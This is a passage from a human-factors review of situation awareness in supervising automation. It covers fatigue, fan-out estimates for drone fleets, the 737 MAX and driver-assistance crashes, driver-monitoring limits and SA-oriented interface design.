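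*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews other effects of fatigue. In one experiment, a long task weakened people's ability to direct their attention deliberately but not their response to conspicuous signals. A tired drone operator may therefore still react to a flashing banner after she has stopped checking the drones that seem to be doing well. In other experiments, tired people explored an interface less systematically and took longer to make their first move in a planning puzzle.

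An operator supervising several drones must also switch repeatedly between them. In most of the experiments that Hinss and colleagues reviewed, tired people lost more time and accuracy when they switched tasks, though one experiment showed no such effect. The loss was smaller when people switched in response to a cue than when they had to remember to switch. This is another reason to show the schedule on the display rather than rely on the operator's memory.

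Professional train drivers made different errors as they became more tired during simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers took unnecessary actions, such as braking too often. Extremely tired drivers stopped making those errors but more often failed to act when they should have. A supervisor who looked only for wrong actions might think an extremely tired driver had recovered.

WAFOS (workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors) groups together stressors that can have opposite effects. Students under threat in Keinan's study answered too soon, whereas tired people were slow to begin. A designer who knows only that operators will be under stress cannot tell whether to prepare for hasty responses or slow ones.

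### Too little to do

Automation can reduce an operator's workload so far that she becomes bored, drowsy or inattentive. Researchers call this underload. They also distinguish active fatigue, which comes from sustained effort, from passive fatigue, which comes from long monitoring with little to do. Automating more of the job can relieve active fatigue but may make passive fatigue worse.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The autopilot changed the aircraft's speed, height, heading or flaps every 8 to 92 seconds. The participants judged whether each change was correct, and they reacted more slowly after longer gaps between changes.

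Ficarella and colleagues attribute the delay to disengagement from the task, but their method allows another explanation. A change was correct if it went in the same direction as the previous one, up or down, so people had to remember the last direction while they waited. After 92 seconds, they may have been paying less attention or may have needed longer to recall that direction.

It is also unclear how long a person can safely monitor. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, performance on classic vigilance tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers' performance on a detection task began to decline only at 40 minutes. The safe limit probably depends on how often events occur and how easy they are to notice, so a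 rule from one workplace may not suit another.

Boredom does not always lead to poor performance. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people monitored simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. The length of the wait affected how bored they were but had only minor effects on how well they intervened. Thirty minutes is much shorter than a working shift, so this result does not rule out larger effects later in a shift.

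A low workload rating is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which ten licensed drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. The pilots rated their workload as low on average, but their ratings of their own SA ranged from 15 to 41 out of 46. A software assistant that warned of risks and recommended responses made no significant difference to either rating. A manager who looked only at workload might conclude that all ten pilots could supervise more drones, including those who rated their SA as low.

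### Fan-out: how many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers estimate how many vehicles a person can supervise with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work by itself before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it right. The number of vehicles is then:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can attend to three others for 20 seconds each, then return to it just as it needs her again. She can therefore supervise 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 drones.

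The calculation assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time is the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator deals with another one, plus the time it waits because she has lost SA and doesn't realise that it needs her. If each drone waits an average of ten seconds because she hasn't noticed its problem, the number she can manage falls from four to 60 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 3.

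Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, mostly students and military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. In the busier session, counting the waits lowered the estimate of how many vehicles one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped. Lost SA accounted for 72% of all waiting in that session and 63% in the quieter one.

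The reduction was smallest, at 36%, when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Operators did worst with a computer that highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. This aid was meant to reduce overload, but it caused attentional tunneling, as operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

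Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost SA whenever a drone had a problem and the person was neither dealing with it nor working on anything else. They did not ask people what they knew, so someone who had noticed the problem and was thinking before clicking on the drone would also have counted as unaware. The 72% may therefore be too high.

Including queue time in the formula is harder to justify than including lost SA. While Drone 2 waits, the operator is working on Drone 4, and the calculation already counts that time as an interaction. If the aim is to measure how much of her time the drones need, adding queue time counts the same seconds twice. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, and this double-counting error at least makes the limit more cautious.

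### Where the formula fails

Both versions assume the operator can work without a break. Four drones that each need 20 seconds in every 80 would keep her busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would take 75% of her time and two would take 50%, so by that standard she should supervise only two.

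The formula also uses averages, but problems do not occur at regular intervals. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn tasks with occasional help from a remote operator, estimates the load of supervising ten robots from measurements of one. In the most demanding of four tasks, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten would take up only 30.8% of the operator's time, but the paper warns that such averages do not limit the number of simultaneous alerts. If the robots needed help at random and independently, then whenever one called, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one of the other nine also needed help.

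But vehicles working in the same place are not independent. In half of Dulchinos and colleagues' trials, bad weather affected all four drones at once. A strong wind over the river would likewise shorten every drone's search time at once, and the operator would be busiest when delays were most dangerous.

The formula can also be too pessimistic when vehicles share a problem. The pilots in the NASA simulation could order all four drones to land with one command, so the fourth drone took almost no extra time. The number of vehicles a person can supervise therefore depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood, who studied fan-out with simulated robots, found little benefit from using more than about eight in a search task. The same paper found no such plateau in some other tasks.

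Fan-out also assumes that all vehicles are alike and that interactions do not take longer as the fleet grows. An operator who returns to one of 15 drones may need more time to recall what it was doing than if she had four. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately.

### Experiments with drones, cars and ships

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can keep track of as many drones as the formula allows. Six experienced drone pilots wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional model of a city centre, in which simulated drones inspected five buildings. From earlier trials, Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone would need 24.8 seconds of attention about every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute missions. The experimenters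 froze each mission three times to ask SAGAT questions.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT score for drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SAGAT score for mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (maximum 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Nearly all the loss of awareness about the drones occurred as their number rose from 5 to 10, which was still within the limit the formula allowed. Their productivity hardly changed over that range. Fan-out seems to have been a reasonable guide to how many drones the pilots could keep working, but a poor guide to how many they could keep track of. A company that judged fleet size by output would not have noticed the pilots' loss of awareness.

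The lower productivity with 15 drones is partly an effect of the task. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, so covering every point would have given an average of only about 35.5 per drone. The fall in awareness also calls for some caution because there were only six pilots, and larger fleets had more navigation faults, which gave the pilots more to report correctly at each freeze.

The pilots' comments suggest that larger fleets led them into a memory trap. One described repeatedly going through a mental checklist of the drones' spacing, the progress of the buildings, the warning sounds and the batteries. With 15 drones, some pilots gave up planning and dealt only with problems as they arose. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building. This would turn 15 separate items into five chunks, but pilots could then miss a single drone in trouble within a group.

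Automated cars that send requests for help raise a similar problem. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote control guided simulated automated cars through road works. Between one and four cars sent requests at once, and people had two minutes to deal with them all. They guided the cars by drawing a path, placing points along a path or choosing one of several paths the computer suggested.

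With more requests, people left more of them unresolved and cars waiting longer. Average workload rose from 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one request to 9.5 with four. Workload varied nearly as much with the method of control, averaging 6.1 when people chose a suggested path, 8.0 when they placed points and 9.7 when they drew the path. When four cars needed help, people who drew paths also missed far more requests than people using the other methods.

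Choosing a path is easy only if the computer can suggest a good one. Colley and colleagues assumed that the car could still plan routes but lacked the permission or confidence to follow them. A car that has stopped because its software has misinterpreted the road may suggest only bad routes, and the operator would then have to recognise this and switch to a slower method. The simultaneous requests were also a severe test, since real cars would often need help at different times.

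In the ship experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people performed worse when they supervised three ships rather than one, when they had 20 seconds to act rather than 60, and when they had no decision support. Neither the experienced navigators nor the video gamers did better overall, so hiring trained navigators may not be enough to make supervising several ships safe.

These experiments and the fan-out formula all deal with one person working alone, but a remote control centre may have several operators, and an overloaded one could pass a ship to a colleague. The colleague would then have to find out what the ship is doing, possibly with only 20 seconds left before a collision. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reviewed 51 publications and found that researchers increasingly study awareness as something a team maintains through its interactions, but still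 lack reliable ways to measure it.

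## How the demons combine in accidents with aircraft and driver assistance

In accidents, several demons often occur together, and one can make the next more likely. For example, a driver who trusts her car to steer may watch the road less and then react late when the car fails to brake. Such accounts are partly interpretation, because a flight recorder shows when a pilot moved a switch, but investigators have to infer what the pilot believed.

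### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in both cases the trouble began with a sensor that measures the wing's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

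Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle seemed too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one of them. On both flights that sensor read far too high, with these results:

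1. The computer concluded that the aircraft was close to a stall, and the captain's control column began to shake as a warning.
2. The false angle also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. They no longer matched the first officer's, so alerts appeared for both disagreements.
3. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down.
4. The pilots brought the nose back up with the trim switches on their control columns. MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again, because the sensor still read high.

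The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

*Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, Endsley's (2019) testimony to the US House of Representatives, described how little information the pilots had. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. No display showed when MCAS was acting or that its sensor had failed. Airlines could buy an angle-of-attack display as an extra, but they had little reason to, since Boeing had told them so little about MCAS, which depended on the angle-of-attack sensor. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

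Pilots could still stop MCAS with two switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew who flew the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely, although they knew nothing about MCAS either. They only had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not have been. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, and it may have helped that he did not have to fly the aircraft.

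After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on using these switches, and the Ethiopian crew followed it. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down, so they had to hold it up by force and try to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel. The engines stayed near take-off power and the aircraft accelerated to about 340 knots, which made the wheel much harder to turn. The crew struggled for about two and a half minutes, then switched the electric trim back on, which also restored MCAS, and lost control.

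Endsley, who had only the preliminary report, thought the crew had probably lost track of their speed because they relied on the automatic throttle. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022, but their American and French counterparts objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

### Which demons were present?

The matches in this table are an interpretation. Several points in Endsley's testimony correspond closely to the list of demons, but neither her testimony nor the accident reports describe the crashes in those terms.

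| What happened | Demon it resembles | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing left MCAS out of manuals and training | Errant mental model | Strong for Lion Air, weaker for the Ethiopian crew, who had the FAA's directive |
| Several alerts appeared, and none identified the faulty sensor or MCAS | Data overload and misplaced salience | Strong |
| Pilots pulled hard on the column while dealing with alerts | WAFOS | Strong |
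| No display showed what MCAS was doing | Out-of-the-loop syndrome | Partial, because the pilots were flying by hand |
| The Ethiopian crew left the engines near take-off power | Attentional tunneling, or out-of-the-loop syndrome with the automatic throttle | Plausible, but nobody can confirm what the crew were attending to |

Out-of-the-loop syndrome usually affects someone who has been watching a machine work. These pilots were working as hard as they could, and were out of the loop only in that a second controller they could not see was moving the same aircraft.

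The demons also reinforced one another. The pilots needed spare attention to find out why the nose kept dropping. But the Lion Air crew had to pull with more than 100 pounds of force, and the alerts led them to run checklists and ask air traffic control to check their instrument readings. Meanwhile, MCAS kept moving the stabiliser, which made the aircraft harder to hold and left the crew even less attention for diagnosis.

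Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it promptly, without extra training. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not simulated the specific failures that could set off MCAS by mistake. Boeing therefore never tested how pilots would respond when the movement came with a shaking column and misleading alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA for better ways to check assumptions about pilots' responses, and for design standards that would help pilots tell what had failed.

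Endsley gave two figures to show that quick, correct responses are far from certain. In a NASA study, the probability of a correct response was 86% for "textbook" emergencies that pilots had practised and only 7% for emergencies they had not. The study is good evidence about MCAS, since nobody had practised for it. Her other figure came from Boeing's records of accidents in which aircraft flew into the ground under control. In 26% of them, pilots responded slowly, wrongly or not at all to a ground proximity warning. This is weak evidence of how often pilots respond badly, because the records leave out flights on which the warning worked.

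Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack became too high. The FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020. The changes to MCAS do much more than better displays could, because they keep the software from causing a failure that pilots would then have to diagnose.

### Endsley's six months in a Tesla

Driver assistance puts drivers in a similar position to pilots, but with far less training. For *Autonomous Driving Systems: A Preliminary Naturalistic Study of the Tesla Model S* (2017), Endsley drove the car for six months and recorded her situation awareness and her problems with the automation.

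She reported gaps in the training drivers receive, difficulty forming a mental model of the system, confusion about modes, unexpected interactions between modes and greater susceptibility to distraction. Her SA also became more variable. The automation changed the task of driving from constantly making small steering corrections to giving separate commands and deciding when each was needed.

A study of one driver can show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is. Endsley had also predicted these problems for decades, so she was more likely than most people to notice them and perhaps to interpret ambiguous moments as examples. But she experienced mode confusion despite knowing more about it than almost any other Tesla owner, so expertise evidently doesn't fully protect against it.

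### A Tesla in Florida

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla's driver had not reacted because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods.

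Autopilot measured the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check whether they were engaged. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report on two later Ford crashes, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. This does not show how long he watched the road, since a person can look ahead without touching the wheel or hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

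After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to detect whether drivers were engaged and to stop their systems from operating on unsuitable roads. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet make such a system. Its later system, BlueCruise, has both safeguards. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode works only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved.

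### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at almost 75 miles an hour, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time.

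The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because he relied too much on the automation. In Endsley's terms, he was out of the loop, and he may also have focused on the screen for too long. Expectation probably mattered too, since traffic was light. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people briefly shown road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one.

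The evidence is mixed on whether the chain started with an errant mental model, in which the driver believed the car would stop by itself. The NTSB found that he understood what BlueCruise could do and that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor. But Ford had programmed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, and the owner's manual did not specifically warn drivers of this. The NTSB gives the threshold as 65 miles an hour, while *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts it at 62. The driver could therefore have known that he was responsible for watching the road without knowing that the cruise control would do nothing in this case.

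Ford chose the threshold to avoid false alarms. At long distances, the sensors can misclassify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason on a highway is dangerous. The car also had a separate automatic emergency braking system, which can respond to stationary vehicles, but only when its detection confidence is high enough. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence at night and at such speeds. So the driver was the only reliable protection against hitting a stopped car, and the conditions gave him little reason to expect one.

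A week later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72 miles an hour, killing two people. The speed limit in the roadworks was 45. The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. She was also probably using a phone. The car's speed reduced the time she had to see the stopped cars from 7.9 seconds to about 5, and a car swerving ahead of her may have reduced it further.

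This crash is much weaker evidence about automation, because a drunk driver speeding through roadworks with a phone could easily have crashed an ordinary car. Still, the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction partly to overreliance on BlueCruise.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. If so, the crashes show why a safety analysis limited to broken parts is inadequate, because the cruise control and the driver camera worked as designed while nobody was watching the road.

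### What the regulators have done

The NTSB can only make recommendations (Michigan Public, 2024), but NHTSA can seek a recall. In January 2025, NHTSA expanded its BlueCruise investigation, which covered an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Ford's partly automated vehicles, and had noticed a pattern of complaints that cruise control failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles. It still had three BlueCruise investigations open at the end of March 2026, according to Shepardson.

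In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot. S&P Global reported that NHTSA opened an investigation the following year into whether the recall had done enough to keep drivers attentive.

From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to have automatic braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour. Between 62 and about 90, the rule requires the brakes to come on but sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 miles an hour would hit the obstacle at about 39 if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62. In one analysis of crash data, that drop in speed reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to less than 1%. Unlike a warning, automatic braking works even if the driver does not look up.

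### Does monitoring the driver work?

BlueCruise warns drivers who look away from the road for five seconds. In the version involved in the crashes, a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat the cycle indefinitely without a warning. The driver would be watching the road 4% of the time and, at 75 miles an hour, would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

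The San Antonio driver's pattern was less extreme. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the system rated him as attentive throughout the last five. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, expects monitoring systems to detect drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds in 30, and to restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Under those criteria he would probably have received another warning.

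It is less clear that the warning would have saved anyone. He had already received two, each with a chime and a message, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead at the second. That warning seems to have brought his eyes back to the road long enough to meet the monitoring system's requirement, but not long enough for him to understand what was in front of him. A system that measures only gaze can detect a failure of perception, the first level of SA, but a failure of comprehension may produce no sign that the camera can detect.

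Drivers can also defeat the camera. After the Philadelphia crash, NTSB investigators asked a person in a similar car to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently classified him as looking through the windshield. It had classified the driver's gaze the same way for the last five seconds before the crash.

Systems that check for hands on the wheel have a different weakness, which is that they give drivers many chances to learn how little they must do to silence the warnings. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers received a first warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at highway speed. Either the drivers often let go or the system often failed to detect a light grip.

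The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, began rating these safeguards in 2024. Among other things, it tests whether a system detects that a driver is looking away or holding a phone-like object, and whether a weight attached to the steering wheel can fool it. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. According to the NTSB, the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, but that is little reassurance when the IIHS rated most systems poor.

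Another approach is to leave the driver more to do. Some systems let drivers share the steering and hold the car less precisely in the middle of the lane. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that this keeps drivers more engaged, because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Another study compared two systems from the same manufacturer and found that drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption. This study is some of the best evidence from ordinary roads for Endsley's automation conundrum, although people who choose a newer system may differ from those who keep an older one.

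Manufacturers can also influence what drivers believe. When the IIHS surveyed owners of three makes of partly automated car, the share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. The NTSB notes that the more comfortable owners also reported doing more unrelated activities while driving. This is consistent with a wrong mental model leading to less monitoring. However, the survey cannot establish which came first, because people who like to use their phones may persuade themselves that the car can manage.

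### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Even if partial automation contributed to these crashes, it could still make driving safer overall by preventing others. In 2024, the IIHS and an affiliated institute reported on studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger, but manufacturers can provide that without automating the steering.

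A lack of evidence does not prove that partial automation has no benefit, because crash rates with and without it are hard to compare fairly. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three per million on other roads, and drive equally far on each. Their average is two. If they use partial automation only on highways and it makes no difference, the crash rate with it on will be one per million miles, or half the average. A manufacturer could truthfully publish both figures and give the impression that the system had prevented half of all crashes. A fair comparison has to use the same kinds of road and similar cars and drivers.

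The count of crashes is unreliable too. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was in use, but they can only report the crashes they learn about. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Companies that collect more data from their cars will tend to report more crashes, so the totals can't be used to tell which system is safest.

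### Warnings before the accidents

Anyone who knows how an accident ended can plausibly explain it as a chain of demons. Warnings written before the accident are better evidence, because their writers did not know the outcome.

Several warnings preceded the second 737 MAX crash. In 1996, an FAA team found that problems with cockpit automation were systemic and came from the design of its interfaces as well as from training, testing and regulation. In 2012, according to congressional investigators, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Koenig (2019), in *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, reported that after the Lion Air crash the FAA estimated there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the next few decades without a fix. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft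 crashed less than five months after the Lion Air one.

The NTSB had identified drivers' overreliance on partly automated cars in 2017. In 2020, after another fatal Tesla crash in which the driver was playing a game on his phone, it asked NHTSA for driver-monitoring standards that would limit disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. Those standards still did not exist when the two Fords crashed four years later.

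These warnings show that people had identified some of the links in advance, but not that every link was present in a particular crash. Regulators and researchers also issue many warnings about systems that never have a serious accident, and those warnings get much less attention.

The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash is a harder test, because the agency acted on an explanation before the next accident. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports that the agency believed its emergency directive was sufficient. The directive treated the problem mainly as a lack of knowledge, assuming that pilots who knew which switches to use could stop the stabiliser until Boeing corrected the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the right switches and still crashed, because they also had to control a badly trimmed aircraft at high speed, with alerts sounding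 and very little time.

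## Designing against the demons: analysis, principles and tests

Designers can look for the demons before an accident. Endsley and her colleagues developed SA-oriented design for this, a method with three phases. Designers analyse what the operator needs to know, design displays and automation that provide it, and test whether operators then know it.

### Working out what the operator needs to know

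The analysis phase is usually a goal-directed task analysis (GDTA). Analysts interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what someone has to know to make each decision well. They then sort the answers by SA level, from projections down to raw data.

In the 2012 slides *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, Endsley recommends asking what operators would ideally want to know, whether or not their current equipment can provide it. A list of the steps they take now would mostly describe the current screen, so a designer who started from it would probably reproduce that screen's faults.

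Suppose the drone operator is deciding whether to recall Drone 3. Her main goal is to find the kayaker, and one of her subgoals is to bring every drone home safely. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| SA level | What she needs to know | This evening's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Projection | Charge on landing if Drone 3 leaves now | 16% |
| 3. Projection | Charge on landing if it leaves in three minutes | 10%, the minimum allowed |
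| 3. Projection | Which drone could finish its stretch of bank | Drone 4, but not Drone 1 |
| 2. Comprehension | Charge needed for the flight home | 24% |
| 2. Comprehension | How much bank is left, and how likely the kayaker is to be there | 300 metres, partly hidden by trees |
| 1. Perception | Charge and position of every drone, wind, ground already searched, time until dark | Drone 3 has 40%, Drone 1 has 31%, Drone 4 has 70% |

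A display that shows how many minutes of searching each drone has left otherwise works well, but it can mislead an operator choosing which drone should take over. Drone 1 has seven and a half minutes and Drone 3 has only three, so the operator might send Drone 1 to finish the stretch. But a drone needs 24% of its battery to fly home from there and must land with 10%. Drone 1 has 31%, so it could not get back with its reserve intact even if it used no power getting there. Its seven and a half minutes apply only where it is now. To choose a replacement, the operator needs to see which parts of the river each drone can still reach.

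The method depends on interviewing experienced operators. When a system is new, analysts have to interview people who do a similar job, such as pilots who fly one drone by hand, and these people may not foresee what they would need to know about four drones. The finished list links each fact to a decision, but it can be very long, and a designer who put every fact on the screen at once would create data overload.

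### Countermeasures and their side effects

Endsley and Jones offer 50 principles for the design phase, grouped under headings such as complexity, alarms, automation and unmanned vehicles. One of the most basic is to organise information around goals. For example, a screen can combine battery charge, wind and distance to show how many minutes of searching are left. Other principles are to show the operator directly what the data mean (comprehension) and what is likely to happen next (projection), so that she doesn't have to work these out, and to keep her aware of all her goals while she pursues one of them.

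The principles do not correspond one to one with the demons. The table lists the main countermeasures for each demon and the other demons those countermeasures can encourage.

| Demon | Main countermeasures | What they can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunneling | Keep an overview of all the drones in sight; interrupt for urgent changes | Data overload, misplaced salience |
| Requisite memory trap | Show the facts for one decision together; let the operator record messages | Data overload |
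| WAFOS | Arrange shorter shifts and relief; remove unnecessary tasks | Out-of-the-loop syndrome, if automation takes over the tasks |
| Data overload | Combine readings into the answer the operator needs | Errant mental model, if she cannot see the assumptions |
| Misplaced salience | Rank alerts and keep the strongest signals for the most urgent | Attentional tunneling, if a strong alert holds her attention |
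| Complexity creep | Remove features, modes and interactions | WAFOS, if she has to do by hand what a feature did |
| Errant mental model | Show the current mode and the next change; train people on the system's limits | Data overload |
| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | Leave the operator real decisions; show what the automation is doing | WAFOS, data overload |

An overview display illustrates these conflicts. It gives an operator absorbed in one video a quick way to check the other drones, but it is also one more thing to read. It adds the least work when it replaces other readings instead of repeating them. Designers should also test it on busy people, since an operator with nothing else to do hardly needs an overview. For a University of Idaho thesis, Vargas had 48 experienced control-room operators monitor overview displays of an industrial plant while keeping up a second task.

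Alerts cause more trouble, because each one competes with all the others. In *Human systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction*, Burgess Limerick described collision-warning systems at mine sites that gave frequent nuisance alarms. These alarms competed with radio conversations and unnecessary sounds from other equipment in the same cabs, and nothing ranked the alarms by importance. The driver heard all of these sounds, even though each supplier may have had a sensible reason for adding its own.

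Burgess Limerick recommended removing the superfluous sounds. A task analysis can help the designer identify them by asking which decision each alert is supposed to change. News that a drone has taken a photograph changes no decision, so it does not need a sound, whereas a failing motor may require the operator to land the drone at once.

### Redesigning a mining shovel

An electric rope shovel is a very large excavator that digs ore and loads it into trucks. Coal Age's *Curing the Crowded Cab* describes how operators ended up with many separate screens, which blocked their view and gave them more data than they could use. In *From Theory to Practice*, Onal, Craddock and colleagues (2013) applied SA-oriented design to the problem.

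The researchers watched three operators work in the cab and interviewed seven others. Some had about 15 years of experience and two had less than six months. Four operators then checked the resulting analysis in two sessions. The researchers also measured what an operator could reach and see from the seat. They recommended two 35.5-centimetre screens, or smaller ones where large screens would block the view.

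The new design combined information that had been on separate systems:

- **Collisions:** A map showed how far the shovel could swing, along with nearby objects located by satellite positioning or proximity sensors. Warnings also appeared on the camera views.
- **Broken teeth:** The steel teeth on the bucket can snap off, travel away in a truck and damage the machine that crushes the ore. An alert could bring up the bucket camera, and another screen helped the operator to find and stop the truck.
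- **Misrouted ore:** Sending high-grade ore to the waste dump can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The system filled in each truck's destination from the type of material selected, and asked for confirmation if the operator changed it.

These features mainly address data overload and the memory trap, since the operator no longer has to remember what each truck is carrying. However, if he selects the wrong material, the system automatically fills in the wrong destination. He then has to confirm the correction, even though he did not have to confirm the original mistake.

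Four operators and two supervisors reviewed the designs. The operators rated how easy the interface was to understand and remember, whether it would make their job easier and whether it would reduce hazards. All four ratings were at least 6 out of 7. This is an encouraging sign that operators would accept the design, but nobody had yet used the screens to load a truck, and Onal and colleagues did not measure SA, errors or collisions. They recommended testing the designs with simulated or real tasks. The white paper *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) goes further and recommends checking safety and performance throughout commissioning and operation.

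### The power grid

The list of demons has been used well beyond Endsley's own projects. In *Slaying the SA-Demons*, Radianti, Gjøsæter and Chen (2021) found applications to maritime accidents, urban conflict, emergency management and power system operation, the last by Panteli and Kirschen (2015). Researchers at SA Technologies had studied SA in electricity transmission and distribution in 2007.

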